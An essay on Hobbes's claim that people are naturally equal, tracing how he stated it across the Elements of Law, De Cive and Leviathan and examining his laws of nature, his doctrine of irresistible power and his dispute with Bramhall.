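# Is Hobbes's Premise of Equal Vulnerability a Fact or a Requirement of Peace?

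## What chapter 13 of Leviathan says about equality

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) based his argument that people need a government partly on the premise that they are naturally equal. His best-known statement of this premise is at the start of chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he argues that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest and because equal time gives people equal prudence. Some readers think Hobbes was reporting a fact about human bodies and minds. Others think he was describing something that people must grant one another if they want peace, whether or not it is true.

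### Hobbes, the civil war and his vocabulary

Hobbes was an early exponent of social contract theory, which justifies a political order by the agreement that rational, free and equal people would make to live under it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, he is infamous for using this method to conclude that people ought to submit to a sovereign with undivided and unlimited power. He wrote *Leviathan* in Paris, where he had fled before fighting between Charles I and Parliament began in 1642. In the book's closing pages he says that "the disorders of the present time" occasioned it, and he mourns a friend, Sidney Godolphin, who died early in the war. He thought the English would never have split into armies if most of them had not come to believe that King, Lords and Commons divided the sovereign power between them.

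The *state of nature*, which *Leviathan* calls the natural condition of mankind, is the condition of people who have no common power over them. Hobbes gives three cases: parts of America as he understood them, countries in civil war, and sovereigns, who face one another like gladiators with their weapons pointed. So the term does not refer to a period of prehistory. Kinch Hoekstra points out in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind* (2007) that people are in this condition whenever they lack a commonwealth, and that civil war puts them in it after they have lived under one.

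In the state of nature everyone has the *right of nature*, the liberty to try to stay alive by using their own power as they judge best. Almost anything might help a person survive a war, so Hobbes concludes that this right extends to everything, "even to one another's body". A *law of nature* limits this liberty. It is a rule, discovered by reasoning, that forbids people to destroy their own lives or the means of preserving them. The first such law is to seek peace where they can hope to get it.

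They get it by forming a *commonwealth*, a political society under a sovereign, who may be one person or an assembly. People can form one by agreeing among themselves, which Hobbes calls institution, or by submitting to a stronger party who would otherwise destroy them, which he calls acquisition. Either way the sovereign needs force because, as Hobbes writes in chapter 17, "covenants without the sword are but words".

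### The opening paragraphs

The first sentence of chapter 13 is more guarded than its reputation suggests. Hobbes says people are equal "in the faculties of body and mind", but concedes that one man is sometimes "manifestly stronger" or quicker than another. He argues that, "when all is reckoned together", the difference is "not so considerable" that one man can claim a benefit another cannot claim as well. He is judging people's differences by whether they are large enough to support exclusive claims.

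Hobbes gives one reason for thinking people are equal in bodily strength. The weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others" who face the same danger. Neither method, whether secret machination such as poison and ambush or an alliance, requires the killer to be as strong as the victim. This is good evidence that everybody can die at somebody else's hands, but weaker evidence that people have about the same powers, because someone who needs five friends to kill an enemy has not shown that he is that enemy's equal.

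Before comparing people's mental powers, Hobbes sets aside the arts that rest on words, and above all science, by which he means skill in proceeding from general and infallible rules. He says that very few people have this skill, and only in a few things, and that nobody is born with it or picks it up while attending to something else. Hoekstra takes this exception as a clue to the method of the whole chapter, in which Hobbes ignores what is too rare to matter and reasons from premises that hold generally but not universally. That is a fair defence so long as science stays rare and the people who have it cannot do much with it against their neighbours. But Hobbes has still excluded the mental power in which people differ most.

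That leaves prudence, which Hobbes says is simply experience. He argues that equal time gives equal experience to all who apply themselves equally to the same things. A farmer of sixty and a boy of sixteen have had neither equal time nor equal application, but Hobbes still concludes that people are more equal in mind than in strength.

Hobbes expects readers to doubt that people are equal in mind, and he attributes the doubt to a "vain conceit" of their own wisdom. People will admit that many others are wittier, more eloquent or more learned, but hardly that many are as wise, since they see their own wit close up and other people's at a distance. He adds that the ordinary sign of equal shares is that every man is contented with his share, and everybody is contented with his share of wisdom. Hoekstra's later chapter "Hobbesian Equality" (in *Hobbes Today*, edited by S. A. Lloyd, 2013) compares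 the remark to the opening lines of Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* and allows that it may be little more than a joke. The argument is weak because contentment shows how people rate themselves, and Hobbes has just said that they rate themselves badly.

### From equality to war

Hobbes then argues that from equality of ability "ariseth equality of hope in the attaining of our ends". He means only that nobody is so outmatched that they give up, not that everyone will succeed equally often. So when two people want something they cannot both have, neither gives way. They become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other, mostly to stay alive and sometimes only for pleasure.

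Hobbes gives the example of a settler. Someone who plants, sows, builds or holds a good piece of land can expect others to arrive "with forces united" and take the crop, and perhaps his life or liberty too. Whoever drives him out then faces the same danger. The invaders come because they have only one man's power to fear. Equality therefore doesn't protect the settler, since two equals can always combine against a third.

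This produces what Hobbes calls diffidence, or distrust. The most reasonable defence against people one distrusts is anticipation, which means mastering as many of them as possible, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be dangerous. A few people go further and conquer because they enjoy it. Because of them, even those who would gladly live "within modest bounds" must conquer too, since they cannot survive for long by only defending themselves.

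Modern interpreters often restate this step as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by holding back, but each does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack. Hoekstra answers the objection that people who meet repeatedly might learn to cooperate, each treating the other as the other last treated them, and so reach peace without a sovereign. He argues that such habits can develop only if starting them carries little risk. In the state of nature, the first misjudgement may be fatal, and killing a stranger removes a future threat, so people have little reason to begin with trust. He also warns that readers who use such models may be tempted to ignore whatever in Hobbes does not fit them, particularly the passions.

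In a separate paragraph, Hobbes says that every man wants his companions to value him as highly as he values himself, and that where no power keeps them in awe he will try to extort that value by doing harm. He adds that people fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". He lists three principal causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people invade for gain; diffidence, which makes them invade for safety; and glory, which makes them invade for reputation. Glory depends very little on equality of ability, since a weak man can resent an insult as fiercely as a strong one. Hoekstra considers it a strength of the theory that it has three causes where one might be enough, because readers who think people are mainly greedy, mainly timid or mainly proud will all conclude that war follows, and a population that mixes all three will go to war sooner.

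For Hobbes, war lasts as long as people are plainly disposed to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even when no one is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. During war there is no farming, trade, building or learning, because nobody can count on keeping what they make, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes offers everyday experience as evidence to readers who distrust this inference. People who live under laws and armed officers still lock their doors against fellow citizens and their chests against their own children and servants.

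In this chain, equality of ability sustains hope at the start and prevents anticipation from ever succeeding. Hobbes tells each person to go on mastering others until no dangerous power is left, and if someone could reach that point, the war of all against all would end in that person's rule. Neither effect requires perfect equality. In chapter 17, Hobbes says that a group is large enough to be safe when the enemy's advantage is not so "visible and conspicuous" as to decide the war in advance and tempt him to attack. That remark concerns groups, but it suggests that the kind of inequality that would trouble the argument is one that everybody can see and that settles the outcome beforehand.

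### Four claims under one word

In the margin beside these paragraphs, Hobbes summed up the sequence as "From Equality Proceeds Diffidence" and "From Diffidence Warre". Equality seems here to be a cause of war. Yet in chapter 15, where Hobbes lists the laws of nature that lead to peace, the ninth law commands everyone to acknowledge others as equals by nature. Izukura's *Hobbes on Human Equality* describes the difficulty in terms of two equalities, one by nature that helps to cause the war and one in rights that is a condition of peace. A finer division, close to the one in Hoekstra's "Hobbesian Equality", gives four claims.

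| Claim | What it says | Where *Leviathan* has it |
|---|---|---|
| Equality of ability | People's powers of body and mind are roughly the same | Chapter 13, first two paragraphs |
| Mutual vulnerability | Each person can die at the hands of others, whether or not the risks are equal | Chapter 13, on the weakest killing the strongest |
| Equal right or liberty | Nobody is by nature subject to anyone else, and all have the same right to preserve themselves | Chapter 14, on the right of nature |
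| Duty to treat others as equals | Everyone must acknowledge everyone else as an equal | Chapter 15, ninth law of nature |

People can be equal in one of these senses without being equal in the others. Suppose Ruth and Tom draw water from the same well and live under no government. Ruth is much stronger and would win nine fights in ten, so they are not equal in ability. But Ruth has to sleep and Tom owns a knife, so they are mutually vulnerable. If a river that neither could cross separated them, they would no longer be vulnerable to each other, but their liberty would still be equal, because neither has promised the other anything and no law binds either of them. If instead they lived on the same bank and were equally strong, but Tom had promised to obey Ruth in return for his life, they would be equal in ability and each could still kill the other. Their rights would be unequal, though,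 because Tom would have given some of his away.

The duty to treat others as equals also varies independently of strength, danger and right. Suppose Tom will share the well peacefully only with someone who treats him as an equal. If Ruth wants peace, she has a reason to treat him that way, even if she is much stronger. She would have that reason even if Tom could do nothing worse to her than foul the water, and even if he had sworn to obey her but would break his oath at the first insult. If Tom were content to be treated as an inferior, she would lose that reason, even if the two were equal in all three respects.

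The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the right of nature among Hobbes's normative assumptions. It treats as empirical his assumption that people are similar enough that nobody is invulnerable or can expect to dominate the rest. If Hobbes's premise is a fact about power, a change in the facts can refute it, and any means of putting a few people beyond the reach of all the others, including AI, might bring that change about. If the premise is a requirement of peace, measuring people's strength will not refute it. A critic would have to show instead that people can live in peace while some refuse to count others as their equals, perhaps because those others would accept a lower place.

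Interpreters have defended four main views of why Hobbes called people equal. The factual reading is that he believed people are roughly equal and built his argument on that fact. *Hobbes on Equality*, which compares him with leading royalist writers of his time, argues that he believed in natural equality and also found it useful. The stipulation reading is that he assumed equality in order to describe a condition in which nobody naturally rules. Hoekstra's acknowledgement reading is that Hobbes called people equal because peace requires everyone to treat everyone as equal. The recognition reading is that acknowledging others as equals expresses the equal worth of persons and is more than a device for keeping the peace.

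## How Hobbes stated the claim from 1640 to 1668

Hobbes had argued for natural equality twice before he published *Leviathan* in 1651. He signed the dedication of *The Elements of Law* in May 1640 and let the work circulate in manuscript. He published *De Cive* ("On the Citizen") in Latin in 1642, with a second edition in 1647. He published a Latin version of *Leviathan* in 1668. Baumgold's *Three-Text Edition of Thomas Hobbes’s Political Theory* (2017) sets the *Elements*, an English translation of *De Cive* and the English *Leviathan* in parallel columns, so readers can see what Hobbes kept, cut and rewrote.

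### The equality passages side by side

The *Elements* has the most surprising wording, because Hobbes concludes that men "ought to admit amongst themselves equality", not that they are equal. His premises are that there is "little odds", or difference, in strength or knowledge "between men of mature age", and that someone weaker in strength or wit can easily destroy someone stronger, since killing a person takes little force. He adds that anyone who claims no more than equality is moderate. The inference is sensible if he means it as advice. A person whom almost anyone could kill should avoid claiming to be better than everyone else, even if their powers are well above average.

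In 1640 Hobbes stated equality as a fact as well as giving advice. His summary of the paragraph reads "Men by nature equal". Later in the chapter he writes of "men by nature equal, and able to destroy one another", and he argues that people should seek peace because they are equal in strength and so nobody can stay safe for long by force.

The corresponding paragraph of *De Cive* does not contain the "ought". Hobbes writes that the human body is brittle, that its strength, vigour and wisdom perish with it, and that even the weakest man can easily kill the strongest. He then defines equals: "They are equals, who can do equal things one against the other". Killing is the greatest thing one person can do to another, so people who can kill each other can do equal things. He concludes that all men are equal by nature and that the inequality we see comes from civil law.

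This reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the definition of equality. Hobbes shows that people are vulnerable to each other and calls this equality. If a club player beats a chess grandmaster once in fifty games, each can checkmate the other. Nobody can do anything greater to an opponent at chess, so by Hobbes's test the two are equals, regardless of how often each wins.

Hobbes also relies more on equality in *De Cive* than he did in 1640. In both early works he argues that each person may judge what his own safety requires, because if another man may judge my danger, I may equally judge his. He adds the words "because we are equal by nature" only in *De Cive*. In *Leviathan* he drops the argument and writes each person's own judgement into the definition of the right of nature. In 1640 he says a right to everything is useless when someone "as strong, or stronger" has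 the same right. By 1642 he describes the rival as a neighbour with "equal right and equal power". He also says in *De Cive* that the moderate man "rightly values his power" while the arrogant man has a "false esteem" of his own strength, which makes arrogance a mistake about a fact as well as a nuisance to others.

In *Leviathan* Hobbes brings in allies, adds the argument about prudence, and leaves out the restriction to adults. He also inserts the phrase "when all is reckoned together", which can mean two things. He may be adding up each person's qualities, so that one man's quick wits make up for his weak arms. Or he may be adding up everything that bears on a fight, including poison, ambush and friends. The next sentence favours the second meaning, because in it Hobbes explains how the weakest can kill the strongest and doesn't mention the weakest having other talents. The difference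 matters because only a balance of qualities would make people equal in ability.

| | *Elements* (1640) | *De Cive* (1642) | *Leviathan* (1651) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom Hobbes compares | Men of mature age | Full-grown men | Men, with no age limit |
| Body | The weaker can easily destroy the stronger | The weakest can easily kill the strongest | The weakest can kill the strongest by secret means or with allies |
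| Mind | Little difference in knowledge | Wisdom dies with the body | Equal time gives equal prudence |
| Conclusion | Men "ought to admit" equality | All men are by nature equal | The differences are too small to support exclusive claims |
| Where distrust comes from | Vain men who want superiority | Partly equality, partly the will to hurt | Equal ability, which gives equal hope |

The last row shows a change in what equality explains. In the *Elements* Hobbes traces general distrust to the variety of people's passions. Some men hope for superiority even when they are weaker than the rest, so moderate people must expect attack. Later in the chapter he says that the danger comes from "the equality between men's forces", but in his account the distrust begins with vanity. In *Leviathan* he derives distrust from equality itself. Disproving equality of ability would therefore damage the 1651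 account of war more than the 1640 account, in which vain men attack whether or not they are likely to win.

According to Hoekstra's chapter in the Lloyd volume, Hobbes removed both of the English text's explicit statements that all men are equal from the Latin *Leviathan*. The statement in chapter 14 had helped explain why promises made on trust are void in the state of nature, "where all men are equal" and judge their own fears, so nobody can count on a power that will enforce a promise. In chapter 15 Hobbes had claimed to have already shown that all men are equal in the condition of mere nature. Hoekstra says the rewritten passage makes clear that Hobbes was attacking the doctrine of a natural hierarchy. But Hobbes kept part of his case for equality. Hoekstra quotes the Latin version of the remark in chapter 13 that people will hardly concede that many others are as wise as they are.

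These cuts reduce a difficulty in the English text of chapter 14. Some paragraphs after the words "where all men are equal", Hobbes says that in the same condition "the inequality of power is not discerned, but by the event of battle". Both statements can be true if "equal" means only that nobody is visibly superior before the fight. On that reading, Hobbes removed a misleading phrase in 1668 and need not have changed his mind.

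### How much weight the revisions can bear

The order of the texts doesn't show Hobbes moving from one view of equality to another. He uses "ought" in 1640, states equality most flatly as a fact in 1642, writes the more guarded "not so considerable" in 1651, and makes the deletions in 1668.

The additions of 1651 suggest that Hobbes thought the truth of equality mattered, since otherwise he would have had little reason to look for better evidence. But he may have wanted that evidence to persuade proud readers, who are more likely to behave as equals if they believe they are equals. The revisions show that he cared whether people found equality credible, but they do not establish whether his argument needed it to be true.

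Baumgold gives another reason for caution, which is that Hobbes composed by reusing and expanding his earlier text. Many writers of the period did the same, and the method made it easy to adapt arguments for new audiences and regimes. A sentence may therefore have survived from 1640 to 1651 simply because he saw no need to change it. Baumgold also notes that when Hobbes made dramatic changes, he tended not to put them in the corresponding places of the later works. In the *Elements*, for example, he praises Aristotle for linking democracy with liberty. In *De Cive* he attacks the same passage, and in *Leviathan* the attack on such views appears in a new chapter. The passages on equality appear in corresponding places in all three works, which is mild evidence that Hobbes thought he was restating one doctrine.

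Small differences in wording between *De Cive* and the other two works are even weaker evidence, because English readers are comparing Hobbes's words with a translator's. In the translation Baumgold prints, there is "no reason why any man" should conceive himself naturally above others, which sounds like a rule about what people may claim. In Hoekstra's translation, no one who trusts to his own powers "can consider himself made by nature superior to others", which sounds like a report of what people's situation allows them to think.

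### The attack on Aristotle's natural rulers

Hobbes returns to equality in all three works when he lists the laws of nature, and each time he sets his view against Aristotle's. He says that Aristotle, in the first book of the *Politics*, founded his doctrine on the claim that some men are by nature worthy to command and others to serve. In *Leviathan* he adds the jibe that by those worthy to command Aristotle meant the wiser sort, "such as he thought himself to be for his philosophy". Hobbes replies that men become masters and servants by consent, not by difference of wit.

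Hobbes says Aristotle's view is against experience as well as reason. Hardly anyone is so foolish that he would rather be governed by others than govern himself, and when men who think themselves wise fight men who distrust their own wisdom, they seldom win. Hobbes later made the second claim stronger. In the *Elements* he says the coarser wits have won "for the most part", while in *Leviathan* he says the supposedly wise do not win "always, or often, or almost at any time".

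Neither observation refutes Aristotle, since a man may prefer to govern himself and do it badly, and the wiser side can lose a war. But they do show that even if natural rank exists, people cannot use it to settle whom to obey without a fight. Hobbes makes this argument openly in the *Elements*. Even if some men really were masters by "inherent virtue", he says, people would never agree on who had the virtue, because each thinks himself at least as able to govern another as the other is to govern him. Hobbes objects on practical grounds that Aristotle's doctrine gives men "colour and pretences" for disturbing the peace, since those who believe in a natural ranking usually expect to be near the top of it.

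Natural equality was already a common doctrine when Hobbes wrote, although he presents Aristotle as the great authority of the day. Hoekstra traces the doctrine through the Roman jurist Ulpian, who held that all people are equal according to natural law, and through Pope Gregory the Great in the sixth century. Soon after 1628, the royalist Robert Filmer set out to attack it as a common opinion. Most who held it saw no conflict with slavery or monarchy, because they thought sin, law or people's own choices had introduced rank later. Hobbes agrees that present inequality has a later origin, and in *De Cive* he gives riches, power and noble birth as examples. But in his laws of nature, he argues that people should acknowledge equality because peace requires it.

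### Acknowledging equality in either case

In the *Elements* Hobbes concedes for argument's sake that people may be unequal, but he does not yet set the two possibilities side by side. He does so in *De Cive* and again in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, where the argument runs as follows:

1. Nature has made people either equal or unequal.
2. If nature has made them equal, they ought to acknowledge that equality.
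3. If nature has made them unequal, they ought to acknowledge one another as equals anyway, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms.
4. So they ought to acknowledge one another as equals.

The conclusion is Hobbes's ninth law of nature, and he calls the breach of it pride. (In *De Cive* it is the eighth law, because there he starts counting after the command to seek peace.)

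The argument is a proof by cases. If Q follows both from P and from the denial of P, then Q is true whether or not P is. This form is valid if the words keep the same meaning throughout. But acknowledging equality seems to mean admitting a fact about people's powers in line 2, while in line 3 it means granting people equal terms. Both cases lead to the same conclusion only if "acknowledge" means granting equal terms in both lines.

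Line 2 then needs a reason, and Hobbes gives none. A statement's truth doesn't create a duty to act on it. All people have livers, for example, but no law of nature commands them to acknowledge one another's. Hobbes's laws of nature serve self-preservation, so equal people must have something to lose by denying their equality. The obvious risk is that those they treat as inferiors will fight. But line 3 already gives that reason for the unequal case, and it refers only to what people think of themselves, so it applies whether they are right or wrong.

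The proof therefore does not need the division into cases. Hobbes could have argued directly that everyone should seek peace, that nearly everyone thinks himself at least the equal of others, and that such people refuse unequal terms. The two cases serve instead as an answer to Aristotle, because a reader who believes in natural rulers can accept the ninth law without giving up that belief.

Each time Hobbes argued that people must be treated as equals even if they are unequal, he gave a different reason. In the *Elements* he says that people will never agree on who is better, and cannot live in peace while each claims more honour than he gives. In *De Cive* he says that unequal people will probably fight over who is to rule. In *Leviathan* he says that they will refuse to enter into peace. This last reason is the most exact, because it identifies one side's refusal of the terms as the obstacle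 to a settlement.

Hobbes also made the law itself more demanding. In 1640 it required every man to acknowledge others as his equals. In the later works it required him to count them equal "by nature", even if they are not. If counting them equal meant believing it, Hobbes would in that case be commanding a false belief. The Latin of *De Cive* suggests an easier demand. Hoekstra explains its phrase *pro aequalibus habeantur* as meaning that people must hold or accept others "as or like equals", and a person can accept someone in this way while privately thinking him inferior.

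### The unstated premise about power

Hobbes's argument for the unequal case has a gap. If people who feel slighted refuse unequal terms, they will not agree to a peace, but their refusal denies peace to everyone else only if they can withhold it or break it. Hobbes needs the premise that they can, and he does not state it in the argument. This premise is about what the slighted can do, so the argument depends on a fact about power, although it seemed not to.

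The example of Ruth and Tom at their well shows the difference. Tom again demands that Ruth treat him as an equal. If he can foul the water or come at night with a knife, she has a reason to grant him equal terms. If he can't do anything like that, and never will be able to, his refusal to accept less does her no harm, and he drinks only when she lets him, even though his opinion of himself is the same in both cases.

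A defender of Hobbes could reply that Ruth is still not at peace with Tom, because Hobbes's definition of war requires only that Tom be disposed to fight, even if he is harmless. But that definition gives Ruth no reason to yield. Hobbes tells people to seek peace because war threatens their lives, and this war cannot hurt Ruth. In *De Cive*, in Hoekstra's translation, Hobbes asks what acknowledging equality can be except attributing it to those "who otherwise would not be required by reason to enter into society". That explains why Tom may reasonably stay out, but Ruth has a reason to bring him in only if she loses something by his absence.

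The premise is much weaker than equality of ability. Tom only has to be able to make life without his agreement worse for Ruth than life on equal terms, even if he cannot beat her. People too weak to do this alone may manage it together. They may not need to threaten anyone, since if Ruth depends on Tom to dig the well, he can refuse to dig, although Hobbes himself writes here about fighting. If only battle reveals who is stronger, Ruth also cannot be sure in advance that Tom is harmless, and reasonable doubt may influence her as much as real danger would. So the premise fails only when some people are too weak to disturb the peace, those above them know it, and nobody expects this to change. Hobbes considers something close to this when he writes about irresistible power.

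Hobbes offers evidence for the premise, though he doesn't label it as evidence. In *Leviathan*, immediately before the two-case argument, he remarks that people who consider themselves wise hardly ever defeat others. In the *Elements* he says that such contests have often happened "in times of sedition and civil war". This evidence is a generalisation from history about who wins fights, so it could stop being true. The two-case argument lets Hobbes give up equality of ability, but he still needs mutual vulnerability or something close to it.

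### What the ninth law requires

Hobbes says that a tenth law depends on the ninth, which a proud man breaks by refusing to count others as his equals. Under the tenth law, nobody who enters into conditions of peace may keep a right for himself that he is not content to let everyone else keep. Hobbes has in mind the rights that people cannot live without, or cannot live well without, such as governing their own bodies, enjoying air and water, and moving from place to place. He calls those who obey this law modest and those who break it arrogant, and he compares arrogance to what the Greeks called *pleonexia*, the desire for more than one's share.

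The tenth law prevents people from satisfying the ninth with good manners alone. The eighth law in *Leviathan* already forbids showing hatred or contempt by "deed, word, countenance, or gesture". A lord could obey that rule and still insist that only lords may use the river. In the *Elements*, Hobbes rules this out by saying that nobody acknowledges equal worth without also granting "equality of benefit and respect".

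Hobbes's eleventh law, which he calls equity, requires a person trusted to judge between others to treat them equally. It is less closely connected to the ninth law than its place in the list suggests. Hobbes argues for it directly from the need for peace, because a biased judge deters people from using judges and leaves them to settle their quarrels by war. In the *Elements* he had used "equity" to mean the granting of equal rights. By 1651 he had divided that idea into modesty, which governs what people demand for themselves, and equity, which governs how a judge treats them.

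Further rules deal with things that people cannot divide. They should use such a thing in common, without limit if there is enough of it and otherwise in proportion to the number who have a right to it. If they cannot share it, they should draw lots for the whole, or take turns and draw lots for who goes first. Hobbes counts being born first, and being first to take possession, as natural lots, so on his account an eldest son who inherits the entire estate has won it in a fair draw. Hobbes also uses equity to explain why nobody may judge his own case. If one party could do it, the other could too, and the quarrel would go on.

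Hobbes limits these duties in two ways. First, he says that the laws of nature always oblige people to want the laws to take effect, but oblige people to act on them only when it is safe. A man who is modest where nobody else is makes himself "a prey to others". Second, a person can consent to be treated as an inferior. Later in the same chapter of the *Elements*, Hobbes says that if someone sees cause to renounce equality and make himself inferior, those who treat him as an inferior from then on do not break the law of nature. Hobbes also holds that in the state of nature a promise made out of fear binds the person who makes it, so a man may lose his claim to equal treatment by promising obedience to someone who would otherwise kill him.

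## What Hobbes says of a power no one can resist

In all three of his main political works, Hobbes says that if natural equality failed completely and someone had power nobody could resist, whoever had it would have a right to rule. He uses this claim mainly to explain why God may rule people and make them suffer, but he also applies it to human beings, so it shows how far his argument depends on facts about power.

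### Keeping an advantage

In the *Elements*, Hobbes argues that people have a right to protect themselves because they are in danger, and that they are in danger because their forces are equal. A man therefore has even more reason to prevent equality "before the danger cometh". If he already has someone in his power, such as a beaten enemy, an infant or anyone else too weak to resist, he may demand whatever security he likes for that person's future obedience. Letting that person go, to gather strength and become an enemy, would defeat the purpose of self-protection. Hobbes concludes that "irresistible might in the state of nature is right", and summarizes the paragraph as "In manifest inequality might is right". He repeats the argument in *De Cive* and adds that a healthy man may do the same to a sick one.

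This advice to stop others from becoming equals is nearly the reverse of the ninth law of nature, in which Hobbes tells people to treat others as equals. The two are consistent only because they apply to different situations. If Tom is free and owns a knife, Ruth should offer him equal terms. If he is tied up at her feet, she may keep him there until he gives her some assurance.

In these passages, "irresistible" describes only one person's hold over another, which may last just a few hours. Hobbes adds in the next paragraph of the *Elements* that nobody can stay safe by force "for any long time", so even a man who holds a captive should seek peace with everyone else.

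### A right that nobody took away

Hobbes considers a much larger power in *De Cive*, where he asks what gives God the right to rule. He says the natural right to everything included a right to rule everyone else. People gave up that right out of mutual fear, because war among equals threatened to destroy them all. But if one man had been so strong that all the others "with joyned forces" could not resist him, he would have had no reason to give it up. He would have kept his right to rule because of his irresistible power, and Hobbes says God has the right to rule for the same reason.

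On this account even the weakest person starts with the right, so power does not create it. Irresistible power only removes the reason for giving it up. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes writes that to derive a right of sovereignty from nature he need only show "in what case it is never taken away". He rejects the view that people owe God obedience out of gratitude for being created, and bases God's right to rule on his omnipotence. A man of irresistible power would likewise have had no reason not to rule and defend everyone "according to his own discretion".

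A right of this kind is only a liberty, and one person's liberty to rule does not by itself oblige anyone else to obey. Hobbes therefore gives a separate account of obligation in *De Cive*. He says that a weaker party who despairs of resisting "cannot but yield", and he counts this as a natural obligation. This obligation is odd because it seems to consist entirely in recognizing that resistance is hopeless, so it would end if the weaker party found a way to resist.

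### Bramhall's objection

Hobbes stated the doctrine most broadly in a dispute about free will with John Bramhall (1594–1663), the Bishop of Derry. They had argued privately in 1645, and Hobbes's written answer was published in 1654 without his consent. According to the editor of Bramhall's *The works of the Most Reverend Father in God*, Bramhall then divided his original paper and Hobbes's answer into sections and printed them with a reply to each. In 1656 Hobbes republished the whole exchange with his comments as *The Questions concerning Liberty, Necessity, and Chance*.

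Hobbes held that earlier causes determine everything people will. Bramhall objected that God could not then justly punish sinners, since nobody deserves punishment for what they could not avoid. Hobbes replied that God's power is enough to justify whatever God does. He argued that God answered Job's complaints by pointing to his own power, without accusing Job of any sin, and that animals suffer and die although they cannot sin. Hobbes wrote that irresistible power justifies all actions "really and properly, in whomsoever it be found", while less power does not.

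Bramhall answered that Hobbes had reversed the proper order, in which justice regulates power. God never does many of the things he has the power to do, because they would be unjust. For example, he would not destroy Sodom while Lot was still in the city, although he had the strength. A judge's right to punish a thief comes from a law against theft and the fact that this person stole, but Hobbes had based the right to punish on strength instead.

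Bramhall also suspected that the doctrine would not stay confined to God. He remarked that *De Cive*, which he attributed to "a friend" of Hobbes's, gave the same privilege to sovereigns, whose power is irresistible only in relation to their subjects. He retold a story about the philosopher Zeno, whose servant was caught stealing and pleaded that destiny had compelled him. Zeno replied that destiny also compelled him to beat the servant. Bramhall asked what would have happened if the servant had seized the stick and beaten Zeno, since the same excuse would have served him equally well. The story is about necessity, but it also raises a problem for any justification from strength, because anyone who becomes the stronger party can claim the same justification.

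Hobbes protested that he had never thought an action just merely because the person who did it was strong enough to escape punishment. He said he had meant only absolutely irresistible power, which puts its owner above all law and "can be no other than the power divine". This is a fair reply to the story about Zeno, whose power Bramhall himself admitted was not irresistible. But Hobbes had used the word more broadly in the 1640s, when he also called a victor's hold over a captive irresistible.

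The reply also fails to meet Bramhall's main objection. Hobbes defines injustice as the breaking of a covenant, so someone who has made no covenants and lives under no law cannot be unjust. A hurricane is never unjust in this sense either. Bramhall used "justice" to mean that each person gets what they are due. Hobbes can show that an irresistible power broke no promise to its victims, but it doesn't follow that they deserved what happened to them.

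### The infant and the captive

The human powers closest to irresistible are a parent's over an infant and a victor's over a defeated enemy. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes derives a parent's dominion from the child's consent, "either express, or by other sufficient arguments declared", and a victor's from a covenant that the defeated person makes. He does not say in either case that strength alone gives dominion.

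The child's consent is hard to take seriously. Without laws of marriage, Hobbes says, the infant is first in its mother's power, and she may feed it or abandon it. It owes obedience to her if she feeds it, or to a stranger who brings it up if she abandons it, because everyone "is supposed to promise obedience" to whoever can save or destroy them. But a newborn cannot promise anything, and in the *Elements* Hobbes says that nobody can make a covenant with those who are by nature unable to accept one. The supposed promise adds nothing to the fact that the infant is helpless. While it is helpless, it cannot endanger its mother or refuse her terms, so the argument for the ninth law gives her no reason to treat it as an equal.

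In the same discussion Hobbes rejects the view that dominion belongs to the father because men are the more excellent sex. He says that men and women do not always differ enough in strength or prudence for the right to be "determined without war". The same objection applies to Aristotle's claim that some people are natural rulers.

Hobbes says that a prisoner in chains owes his captor nothing and may justly escape, or even kill him. The prisoner owes service only after he has promised it in return for his life and the liberty of his body, and the victor has trusted him with that liberty. The promise binds him even though he made it out of fear, since otherwise no terms of peace between enemies would hold.

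A victor who accepts this bargain gains a worker he does not have to guard. This is an advantage only because guarding people takes resources and is dangerous, so the bargain is a sign that the victor's power has limits. In *De Cive*, Hobbes imagines a ruler whose power has no limits, a man from whom his subjects could not hide their malice and whom no human power could resist. People would not need to swear oaths to such a man, because he could detect and punish every broken promise. Irresistible power therefore requires knowledge as well as force, since even a king with many soldiers lacks it if his cook can poison him unnoticed.

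### Why nobody stays irresistible alone

Hobbes never lists the reasons an adult cannot keep such a power, but they are easy to collect. Even the strongest have to sleep, and the healthy man who masters a sick one will be sick himself some day. In *De Cive* Hobbes says that in the state of nature it would be almost a miracle if even the strongest reached old age. Anyone who tries to escape the danger by mastering more people soon needs helpers to watch them, and the helpers can turn on him. According to chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, the greatest human power is made up of the powers of many people united by consent, which one person can direct but cannot supply alone.

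The phrase "for any long time" matters because small risks add up. Suppose a strongman has a one in a hundred chance of being killed by his inferiors in any given year. Over forty years, that chance rises to about one in three, which gives him a good reason to seek peace.

The same arithmetic exposes a weakness in Hobbes's position. He exempts only a man whose power is irresistible, although the reason for the exemption, that such a man has nothing to fear from others, comes in degrees. If the yearly risk were one in ten thousand, the risk over forty years would be about 0.4 per cent, and the strongman might well run greater risks by giving up his advantage. He would still not be irresistible, and Hobbes told Bramhall that no lesser power justifies anything. But the strongman would have almost none of the fear that was supposed to make him accept equal terms.

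### What would force the army

Hobbes applied the point about helpers to governments in *Behemoth*, a dialogue about the English civil war that he finished around 1668. One speaker says that the power of the mighty "hath no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". Later Hobbes asks what can force people to obey the laws if they do not know their duty. If the answer is an army, he asks, "what shall force the army?" He mentions the trained bands, a citizen militia whose London units had served Parliament against the king, and the janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's household troops, who had killed Sultan Osman.

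A commander can threaten disobedient soldiers with other soldiers, and threaten those soldiers with still others, but he will eventually run out of soldiers. Each soldier may obey because he fears all the rest. That fear can keep an army together for years, but only while each soldier expects the others to obey. This expectation is an opinion, and if it changes overnight, the commander is left with only his own strength.

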